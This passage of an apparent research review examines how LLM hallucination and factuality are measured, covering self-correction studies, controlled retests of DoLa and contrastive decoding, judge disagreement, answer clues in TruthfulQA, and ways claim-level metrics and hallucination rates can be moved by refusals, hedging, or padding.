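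Modern reasoning models check their work without being asked, but the checks rarely change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reflections that eight such models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reflections took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

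Examples with many reflections were still useful in training. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on solutions cut off at the first answer. Nearly all of this gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. The analysis doesn't count mistakes that a model fixes before reaching its first answer, so it may understate the value of self-correction within the reasoning.

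Some evidence suggests that models can correct errors in their own reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models. The models, including some with no training in long reasoning, often recovered within the same response. However, a planted error may be easier to detect than a mistake the model is confident in. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, most corrected traces still ended in a hallucination.

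Asking a reasoning model to review its answer again has mixed results. In Zhang's tests on GSM8K, one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. The Phi result is weak evidence because a token limit cut off about half of the model's initial reasoning. Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports Li's finding that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger ones did.

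Results from trained models have weakened the claim that models can't correct their own reasoning, but the strongest evidence comes from mathematics. For facts, a trained check may mainly help the model decide when not to answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to verify their own factual answers and compared them with a method that tests a model's knowledge before letting it answer. That method made answers more precise but often left more than 70% of HotpotQA questions unanswered. The trained models also gave fewer wrong answers, but attempted many more questions.

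## Do the reported gains hold up in controlled tests?

Most of the gains reported for DoLa, contrastive decoding and similar methods come from their developers' own tests, often on models with little or no instruction tuning. Two studies retested such methods, one on text models and one on models that read images, and found that much of the improvement disappeared when they were compared with greedy decoding and other simple alternatives. Asking a model to reason before it answers improved results more reliably, though not on every test.

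### Fifteen methods on instruction-tuned models

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested 15 methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though not every method on every model. The original LLaMA-7B answered about 25% of TruthfulQA questions both truthfully and informatively. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at 61% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 76%, so a decoding method has fewer errors to fix.

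The study used six controls, which Sun also turned into a seven-point checklist for anyone who claims a gain in truthfulness:

1. Report how much the training data overlap with the test.
2. Use judges from more than one model family and report how well they agree.
3. Have the judge grade identical answers with at least two different prompts.
4. Beat simple changes to temperature and top-p under the same conditions.
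5. Report separate results for answers of similar length and for answers that aren't refusals.
6. Give confidence intervals, calculated by redrawing the test questions at random at least 1,000 times.
7. Run the test with at least three random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance.

Only a few methods were tested on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. They include TRACE-LD, a *learned adapter* (a small trained network that adjusts a model's logits), and self-critique, a two-pass form of self-revision. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

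| Method | Truthful and informative | Change in points (95% interval) | Questions gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61.1% | | |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1% | +1.0 (−1.6 to +3.5) | 61 / 53 |
| Learned adapter | 59.1% | −2.0 (−4.9 to +1.1) | 72 / 88 |
| Self-critique | 64.1% | +3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6) | 68 / 43 |

Self-critique is the only method with a statistically significant gain (p = 0.021), but it would narrowly miss the usual corrected threshold for three comparisons, about 0.017. In an earlier run on 100 questions, self-critique gained 12 points.

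DoLa, contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention were tested only on those 100 questions. Greedy decoding scored 59%, the best of seven DoLa settings 58%, contrastive decoding 57% and inference-time intervention 56%. The differences are only one to three questions, too small to show that the methods make answers worse. But a gain as large as the 12 to 17 points that DoLa's developers measured on older models would probably have shown up.

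Sun also had to reimplement DoLa and inference-time intervention, because the official code doesn't support Llama 3. A flaw in Sun's versions could explain some of the difference. Sun estimates that even on the full benchmark, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more, so a real gain of 1 or 2 points could have gone unnoticed.

### Fewer falsehoods, but less information

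Contrastive decoding made answers more truthful but less informative, both in Sun's tests and in those of DoLa's developers. As Sun raised the weight on the subtracted prediction from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were both fell from 66% to 40%.

False answers fell from 16% to 7%, while answers that were true but uninformative rose from 18% to 53%. The share of answers that were both true and informative therefore fell from 66% to 40%, a loss of about three useful answers for every false one avoided.

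The weakest contrast setting scored 66%, compared with 59% for greedy decoding in the 100-question comparison. A slight contrast may therefore help, unless the two runs used different questions or grading.

### The same answers, three different judgements

The choice of judge mattered more than most of the methods. Sun had language models grade the same two sets of answers in three ways.

| Judge | Greedy decoding | Learned adapter | Difference |
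|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed rubric | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

A researcher using the first judge could report a small gain, while one using the third would report a large loss. Without human grades, we can't tell which judge is most accurate. The 3.1-point gain from self-critique is also uncertain, because it is small compared with the disagreement between judges.

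Sun's evidence about overlapping training data is less convincing. The adapter gained 7.5 points after training on data that overlapped with 27% of TruthfulQA, but only 1 point after training on HaluEval, a separate hallucination benchmark. Sun concludes that overlap inflated the gain. But in another of the study's experiments, the same amount of overlap lowered the score by 1.5 points. Keeping training and test questions apart is still sensible, but these results don't show how much difference it makes.

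### What chain of thought adds

Prompting the models to reason first gave the most consistent gains. These are Sun's results on three benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Learned adapter | Self-critique | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA | 61.1% | 59.1% | 64.1% | 73.0% |
| | HaluEval QA | 36.6% | 30.8% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| | TriviaQA | 75.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
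| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 76.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| | HaluEval QA | 39.0% | 38.5% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| | TriviaQA | 62.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 78.8% |

Chain of thought raised five of the six scores, by 5.6 to 29.5 points, and left Qwen's TruthfulQA score almost unchanged. Llama's 73.0% on TruthfulQA seems to come from a run of 200 questions. Self-critique scored 73.5% in that run but 64.1% on the full set, so the gain from chain of thought might also shrink on the full set.

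Longer answers don't explain the improvement. When Sun told Llama to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75.0% with answers averaging 245 characters, compared with 554 for greedy decoding. The order of reasoning and answer did matter, which fits the research on snowballing. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.5%, slightly below the greedy score of 61.0% on the same questions.

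None of the five models is current, and none was trained to produce long chains of thought. Prompting for reasoning also tended to help less where the model already did well. It added 16 points to a starting score of 63%, but only 2 points to one of 90%. Self-critique, by contrast, produced its largest TruthfulQA gain, 13 points, in the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Invented software packages

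Researchers can check these findings in programming, because a program can look up whether a recommended software package exists. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in four programming languages. It also measured whether the recommendations were relevant, since a model can avoid inventing packages by naming hardly any.

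On average, greedy decoding balanced avoiding invented packages and recommending useful ones better than the alternatives, which included DoLa, contrastive decoding, self-revision and looking up packages in a registry. Registry lookup reduced package invention in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. When prompts contained fake package names, lookup and self-revision both did better than any method that only changed token choice. Greedy decoding is therefore a strong baseline for ordinary requests but offers little protection against misleading prompts.

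### A shift towards "yes" in image-reading models

Contrastive decoding is also popular for models that answer questions about images. *Visual contrastive decoding* takes the model's prediction for the original image and subtracts its prediction for a noisy copy. The noisy copy is supposed to bring out what the model would guess with little use of the image, so that the subtraction removes those guesses.

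In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, a NeurIPS paper, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested contrastive decoding on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the object is present in exactly half the cases. They found that when the image is noisy, the model often misses objects and answers "no". Subtracting that prediction from the one for the original image therefore pushes the final answer towards "yes", whether or not the object is there.

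The table compares the method with greedy decoding on two sets of POPE questions, using the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns can be calculated from the others because half the objects are present. For example, the percentage of absent objects for which the model answers "yes" is 50 plus its overall percentage of "yes" answers, minus its accuracy.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects found | Absent objects claimed |
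|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| | Contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| | Contrastive | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

More "yes" answers raised the model's accuracy on the COCO questions, where it had answered "no" too often, but lowered it on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often. In both cases the model more often answered that absent objects were present, which is the error the method is meant to prevent.

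Yin and colleagues then built two sham remedies unrelated to how the model uses the image. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the COCO questions, these scored 87.6% and 89.6%, similar to the 88.6% for visual contrastive decoding.

### How the cut-off imitates greedy decoding

Many papers compare contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling. This gives contrastive decoding a second advantage, because its plausibility cut-off can raise accuracy when a model samples, even without the subtraction.

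In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a model is asked whether an image contains a mobile phone. The correct answer is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling therefore gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The usual cut-off excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which here means any token below 9.12%. That excludes "yes", so the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding.

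With only two possible answers, the cut-off removes the less likely one whenever the other's probability is above $1/1.1$, or about 90.9%. Below that, both answers remain and the cut-off changes nothing. It therefore makes sampling nearly greedy only on questions where the model gives one answer a high probability.

To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues applied the cut-off by itself. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the three GQA question sets.

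| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 83.8% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 85.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Sampling with visual contrastive decoding | 86.6% | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 89.4% | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gain on two of the sets and a little over half on the random set. The paper's text puts the gain from it at about 2.5%, but the paper's table shows gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models. Greedy decoding does better than all of them, and it needs neither a noisy image nor a second prediction.

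### Later tests with images

Yes-or-no questions are a narrow test, so Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also examined image captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They measured the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture. Self-introspective decoding, in the table below, subtracts a prediction based on the least informative parts of the image.

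| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The contrastive methods in this test sampled their words, which puts them at a disadvantage against greedy decoding. But Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their comparison, and visual contrastive decoding still raised the share of faulty captions from 21.6% to 25.4%.

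Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of a similar size. With the noise, LLaVA's share of faulty captions fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. If the adjustment carried useful information about the image, noise should have done worse.

Other contrastive methods have stronger evidence. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the object in an image from five options, which removes the bias towards "yes". They compared the raw scores before any cut-off to see whether the subtraction favoured the real object over the false ones.

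| Method, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Questions where the subtraction favoured the real object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% |

Instruction contrastive decoding subtracts a prediction made with a misleading instruction, and AvisC alters how the model uses parts of the image. AvisC and self-introspective decoding improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question format, while visual contrastive decoding never did. These accuracies were measured with sampling and have no greedy baseline, so the practical gain may be smaller than it looks. Even so, the first column is direct evidence that some subtractions favour real objects, at least when the model chooses from a list. Yin and colleagues' conclusion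 that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce hallucination is therefore too broad, though it fits visual contrastive decoding well.

Scoring code can also create differences as large as the reported gains. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) compared two ways of reading an answer from LLaVA's token scores. The first used the scores of "yes" and "no", tokens the model never generated in 9,000 questions because it always used capitalised versions with a space in front. The second used a set that included the tokens the model did generate, which raised a combined measure of precision and recall by 6.13 points on the adversarial questions.

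That is more than the gain reported in five of the six papers they surveyed. None of the six states how the answers were read, so the finding doesn't show that any of those gains is false, but it means baselines from different papers can't safely be compared.

### Answering TruthfulQA without the question

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version has a different weakness, which is that the options can contain clues to the correct answer. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), describes two simple tricks for exploiting these clues in *Gaming TruthfulQA*. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "water can be turned into wine" would also be correct, so the first can't be the only right answer. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, since the wrong options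 are often variations on the same misconception.

A decision tree that combines the tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question, though this is probably a slight overestimate. A working version, which used a language model to apply the tricks, got about two thirds right. Random guessing would get 22%.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a reply from the benchmark's creators, introduces a version with one true and one false option per question. It argues that older results are probably still valid, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version than on the old one. This is weak evidence, since guessing alone scores 50% with two options. A better argument is that the original scoring method calculates the probability of each answer separately, so a model never sees the options together and can't pick the odd one out. DoLa's multiple-choice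 tests used this method, so the tricks don't explain its gains.

The new version also contains clues to the true answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on half of the answer pairs without the questions. The model then picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% using only six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. According to the project's summary page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Part of this gap is expected in a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no". But a decoding method could raise its multiple-choice score just by making negations more probable, without improving the model's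 recall of facts.

The clues may not have changed which models rank highest. Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs, keeping 476 of 790, and the ranking of 14 models stayed much the same. A ranking of decoding methods could be less stable, because the methods often differ by only a few points.

Sun's TruthfulQA results avoid this problem because the models wrote their own answers. HaluEval QA, which Sun used both as training data for the adapter and as a benchmark, has even stronger clues. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. It isn't clear whether this affected Sun's scores, but the large HaluEval gains from chain of thought and self-critique need confirmation on another test.

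### Replies and newer models

The developers of DoLa, inference-time intervention and visual contrastive decoding do not appear to have published replies to Sun or to Yin and colleagues. Developers of related methods continue to report gains. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that matches or beats DoLa on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but leaves written answers to future work.

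*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives a more serious counterexample, because it tests written answers. Its method shifts a model's internal activity, as inference-time intervention does. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the product of the truthfulness and informativeness rates by about 17%. More than 96% of answers were still informative, so the gain can't come from the model saying less. The result still needs an independent test with more than one judge.

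I also found no controlled comparison of these methods on current reasoning models. The closest substitute is Sun's chain-of-thought results, which come from older models that reasoned only because they were prompted to. Those results don't show whether a token-level method would help a model that already reasons at length or disrupt its reasoning.

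## How can one tell fewer falsehoods from a change of style?

Suppose a model writes a biography of Mark Bils and gets his birthday wrong. A new decoding method could lower the model's hallucination score by correcting the date. It could also lower the score by leaving the date out, giving only the year, putting "probably" before the date or refusing to write the biography. Adding unnecessary true sentences would lower the score too, because the false date would then be a smaller share of the text.

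Only a corrected date shows that the model now gets a fact right that it previously got wrong. Some of the other changes help readers, but a score that treats all the changes alike can make a cautious or wordy model look knowledgeable. A second measurement can usually show the difference.

| Change in the answer | What it can improve | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims | Number of false claims, factual precision | True claims per answer |
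| Coarser or safer claims | Factual precision | Specificity |
| Hedges | Number of confident errors | Whether hedged claims are wrong more often |
| Refusals | Error rate | Share of questions attempted |
| Repeated or trivial truths | Factual precision | Distinct, informative claims |

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for scoring long answers. A language model splits an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker compares each with Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies.

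This score measures factual precision, so it doesn't measure how much the answer covers. The average includes only the people the model wrote about, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

Measured precision also depends on how the checker splits a sentence into claims. If the checker counts the full date as one claim, "Mark Bils is an economist born on March 22, 1958" contains one true claim and one false claim, for a precision of 50%. If the checker separates the day from the year, two of the three claims are true and precision rises to 67%.

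*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang, Song and colleagues, 2024) replaces Wikipedia with web search. Its checker, SAFE, splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It then drops claims irrelevant to the question, searches Google for evidence about the rest and checks whether the results support them.

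They also added a measure of coverage, based on the number of supported facts $K$ that a reader is assumed to want. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The table compares a longer answer that has some errors with a short one that has none.

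| Answer | Precision | F1 with K = 3 | F1 with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 claims true | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3 of 3 claims true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The short answer scores higher if the reader wants three facts, but lower if the reader wants ten. The ranking reverses between $K = 4$ and $K = 5$, so choosing $K$ requires a judgement about what the answer is for.

VeriScore, the checker that Chen and colleagues used to compare reasoning models, changes the first and last steps of this procedure. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed it to extract only claims that evidence could verify, because splitting up advice or opinion produces statements that no search can confirm or refute. It sets $K$ for each kind of task to the median number of claims that the tested models produce.

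F1@K discourages very short answers, but it can reward guessing. As long as an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, where $T$ is the total number of claims. Adding one more claim, with a probability $q$ of being true, raises the expected score whenever

$$q > \frac{S}{T+K},$$

which is half the current score. The three-claim answer above, with a score of 0.46, would therefore gain from any extra claim with more than a 23% chance of being true. Adding one true claim and three false ones would raise its score from 0.462 to 0.471. Few readers would call that an improvement.

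It is safer to publish the numbers of true and false claims beside the combined score, because those counts don't depend on $K$. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' test on biographies, the best version of Chain-of-Verification cut the false facts per biography from 7.3 to 3.5 and the true ones from 9.3 to 8.8. With $K = 10$, F1 would rise from about 0.70 to 0.79. With $K = 64$, one of the values that Wei, Yang and colleagues used, F1 would be 0.23 with or without Chain-of-Verification.

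### Repeating the obvious

Precision and F1@K both weight every claim equally. Suppose an answer contains three true claims and three false ones, and the model then restates one of the true claims in six different ways. If the checker counts every restatement, precision rises from 50% to 75% and F1 with $K = 10$ rises from 0.38 to 0.82. The coverage term makes the problem worse here because it counts repetition as extra information. Trivial claims such as "Mark Bils is a person" and "he was born" have the same effect.

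Jiang, Zhang, Weir and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that repeated and obvious claims can inflate existing precision scores. They add a filter between the splitter and the checker. The filter weights each claim by how surprising it is, given only bland background statements such as that the subject is a person. It then keeps only one of any two claims that imply one another, choosing the set with the greatest total weight.

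In the example, the filter should remove the six restatements and return precision to 50%. "He was born" gets almost no weight because it is true of every person, while a full date of birth gets a lot of weight.

The filter depends on another model to judge whether one claim implies another, and that model can merge two different facts. The filter also can't do much about a writer who sticks to safe but substantial facts. For example, a biography that gives a scientist's nationality, field and employer but avoids every date contains nothing repetitive or trivial. Evaluators still need to count true claims and measure how specific they are.

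### Separate numbers for short answers

A grader can mark each reply to a short question as correct, incorrect or declined, which makes the trade-offs easier to see. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 60%, its error rate 10% and its abstention rate 30%. It got 14% of its 70 attempts wrong, and of the 40 questions it didn't get right, it answered 25% incorrectly instead of declining.

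Any of these percentages could be called the "hallucination rate", and they can move in different directions. If the model learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would have 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. The share of attempts that were wrong would fall from 14% to 11%, but the error rate among questions it didn't get right would double from 25% to 50%, even though the model had made no new mistakes.

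AA-Omniscience uses that last definition. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table shows four leading models at their high or maximum reasoning settings. Its published figures come from the leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October. The other figures, including all the shares of wrong answers, are calculated from these and are therefore approximate.

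| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 24% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, yet its hallucination rate was about 69%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 69% and declined to answer the rest. About one in four of its definite answers was false.

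Fable and Argon have the same net score, but Fable got about 20 more questions in every hundred right and about 20 more wrong. Someone who can easily check an answer might therefore prefer Fable, though Argon would be better for anyone who can't. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues' rule sets for a 75% confidence threshold, Argon would score about 42 and Fable about 2.

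The same pattern appeared in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the top accuracy of 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead in the net score to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model led on accuracy and Google's two models had the lowest hallucination rates, so these tendencies aren't fixed for each company.

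A low hallucination rate is little evidence of how much a model knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page shows that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original question set in September 2026, at 1%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have beaten all but three of the models in the 2025 launch results.

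The company's broader Intelligence Index counts the two behaviours separately. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. The program that always declined would thus earn a third of the credit for AA-Omniscience. That is only 5% of the whole index, but it shows why accuracy has to be reported alongside the hallucination rate.

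A model can also lower its rate by replacing wrong specific answers with partial ones, because the formula counts partial answers in the denominator but not among the errors. If a model has 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, its rate is 50%. If 15 of the wrong answers become partial, the rate falls to 12.5% with no change in accuracy. Users may well prefer the partial answers, as with "1958" for Bils, but reporting them separately would show that the model had become less specific rather than better informed. Scoring against Yona and colleagues' multi-level answers would also give credit for the level of detail that a model gets right.

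The question set can matter as much as the model. On the original questions, Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed public and very easy questions, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Argon's hallucination rate fell to 4%, while Astra's only fell to 50%. Faulty questions may explain part of Argon's drop, because a wrong answer key can make a correct reply count as a hallucination, which matters most for a model that makes few real errors. Either way, rates from the two versions are not comparable.

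Small gaps within one version also need care. Each model answers the index's 3,000 questions once, so a net score like Opus 5.5's has a margin of error of almost 3 points either way. Its 2-point lead over Argon and Fable is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while Carbon's 8-point lead is stronger evidence.

### Errors against coverage

Opus and Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but they also attempted more. Opus gave definite answers to about 20 more questions per hundred than Carbon did, and got about 7 of those right and 13 wrong. Carbon might have got as many right if it had guessed more often. A single run can't show whether it would have, because accuracy depends on both a model's knowledge and how readily it answers.

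One can separate the two by varying how readily the model declines to answer and measuring its coverage and risk at each setting. *Coverage* is the share of questions it attempts, and *risk* is the share of those attempts that are wrong. If one model has a lower risk than another at the same coverage, the difference is not due to it declining more often.

Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment gives two such points for GPT-5-mini. In its usual setting, the model attempted 36.8% of the questions and got 57% of those attempts wrong. With an added note to guess, it attempted 98.5% and got 78% of those wrong.

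In its usual setting, GPT-5-mini tended to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong. If it had answered a random 36.8% of the questions, about 78% of those answers would still have been wrong, but the actual figure was 57%. This ability is useful, even though it adds no facts.

The same calculation works for decoding-time methods. In Kalai and colleagues' later experiment, answering twice and abstaining on disagreement cut GPT-5's coverage from about 93% to 56%, and its risk from 47% to 25%. Random abstention would have left the risk at 47%. But another signal, such as the model's stated confidence, might reach 25% or less at the same coverage with half the computation. Evaluations should therefore compare a new method with simple ways of declining the same number of questions, as well as with a model that answers everything.

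Researchers can vary caution by changing the confidence a model needs before it answers, the penalty stated in the prompt or the number of samples that have to agree. They need to compare methods at several settings because one method may be better at picking out the safest fifth of the questions and another at deciding about the harder ones.

### Does stated doubt match real doubt?

Hedges are informative if hedged claims are true less often than firm ones. Suppose a model makes 60 firm claims and 40 hedged ones, and 74% of all the claims are true. If 90% of the firm claims and 50% of the hedged ones are true, the hedges help the reader decide what to check. If 74% of each group are true, the hedging is merely a habit and doesn't help the reader, although it still reduces the number of false claims stated confidently.

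*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* compares the wording with the model's own consistency. The method samples further answers to the same question and takes the share that don't contradict a claim as the model's confidence in it. It then compares this with the claim's decisiveness, which a language model judge rates from the wording. For an answer with the set of claims $A$,

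$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \left|\,\text{decisiveness}(a) - \text{confidence}(a)\,\right|.$$

Suppose ten further samples give Bils's birthday, and only two agree with March 22. A flat statement that he was born on March 22 has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.2, so its faithfulness is 0.2. Hedging the statement until the judge rates its decisiveness at 0.3 would raise its faithfulness to 0.9, though the date would still be false.

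By default, the models in that 2024 study answered decisively even when their samples disagreed. Prompts that asked them to express uncertainty produced more hedges, but the hedges didn't match well with how much the samples disagreed. A method that only adds cautious language could therefore look safer without reliably warning readers.

A model can also be faithful to its own doubt and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is asked when the Declaration of Independence was signed and answers "July 4, 1776" in every sample. Stating that date firmly is faithful because its samples all agree, but the date is a misconception. A complete test needs to compare hedges with the truth as well as with other samples.

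Claim checkers can complicate the comparison by handling hedged claims differently. One checker may strip "probably" from a claim and mark the rest as false, while another may treat the hedged claim as unverifiable and skip it. The same sentence then lowers precision in one test and is left out of the other. Counting hedged claims separately helps, and at least one developer does something similar. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* draws attention to a "hedging rate" in Google's results and argues that journalists may be better served by a model that hedges more than by one that always answers. That would be true if the model hedged the claims it was more likely to get wrong.

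### Measuring detail without counting words

A longer text usually has room for more detail. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, used descriptions of images to test whether word count is a good measure of informativeness. They define specificity by what a description rules out. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it fits fewer possible images.

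Researchers took 5,000 photographs, each with five human captions, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of longer description. One padded a single caption without adding anything, for example by turning "playing a video game" into "engaged in the activity of playing a video game". The other combined details from all five captions. A separate model, CLIP, then scored how well each description matched every photograph. The higher the right photograph ranked among the 5,000, the more specific the description was, because a vague description fits many other photographs as well.

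| Description | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| Padded caption | 34.2 |
| Original human caption | 26.8 |
| Details from five captions | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's own description | 7.9 |

The padded captions were longer than the originals but slightly less specific. Kapur and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP had probably seen the originals in training. That wouldn't explain the much larger gap between padded and combined captions, which remained when the researchers controlled for length. Thirty people who chose between captions of similar length also preferred the combined ones to the padded ones.

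The way a prompt limits length also affected how specific the descriptions were. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible shortened its descriptions and made them slightly more specific. A 200-character limit produced less specific descriptions than the request for concision, even when descriptions of the same length were compared. Two systems with the same average word count may therefore give readers very different amounts of information.

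The measure is better suited to large comparisons than to judging a single description. After accounting for length, the difference between padded and combined captions explained less than 2% of the variation in rank. CLIP also can't process long texts and handles spatial relations poorly.

Specificity has to be checked together with truth. When the researchers made 37 accurate captions false by changing one detail in each, the average rank worsened from 17 to 31, because CLIP could compare the words with the picture. A text-only measure usually can't make such a comparison. On Ellinger and Groh's scale for dates, the false date "March 22, 1958" gets the maximum score for precision, as does Bils's real birthday.

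A tester could apply the same idea to biographies by hiding the subject's name, showing the text to a reader or a model, and asking which of a hundred similar people it describes. "An economist born in 1958" would fit several of them, while a list of his papers would fit only one. If a decoding method raised factual precision but made the subject harder to identify, part of its gain would have come from vagueness.

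### When the judge is wrong

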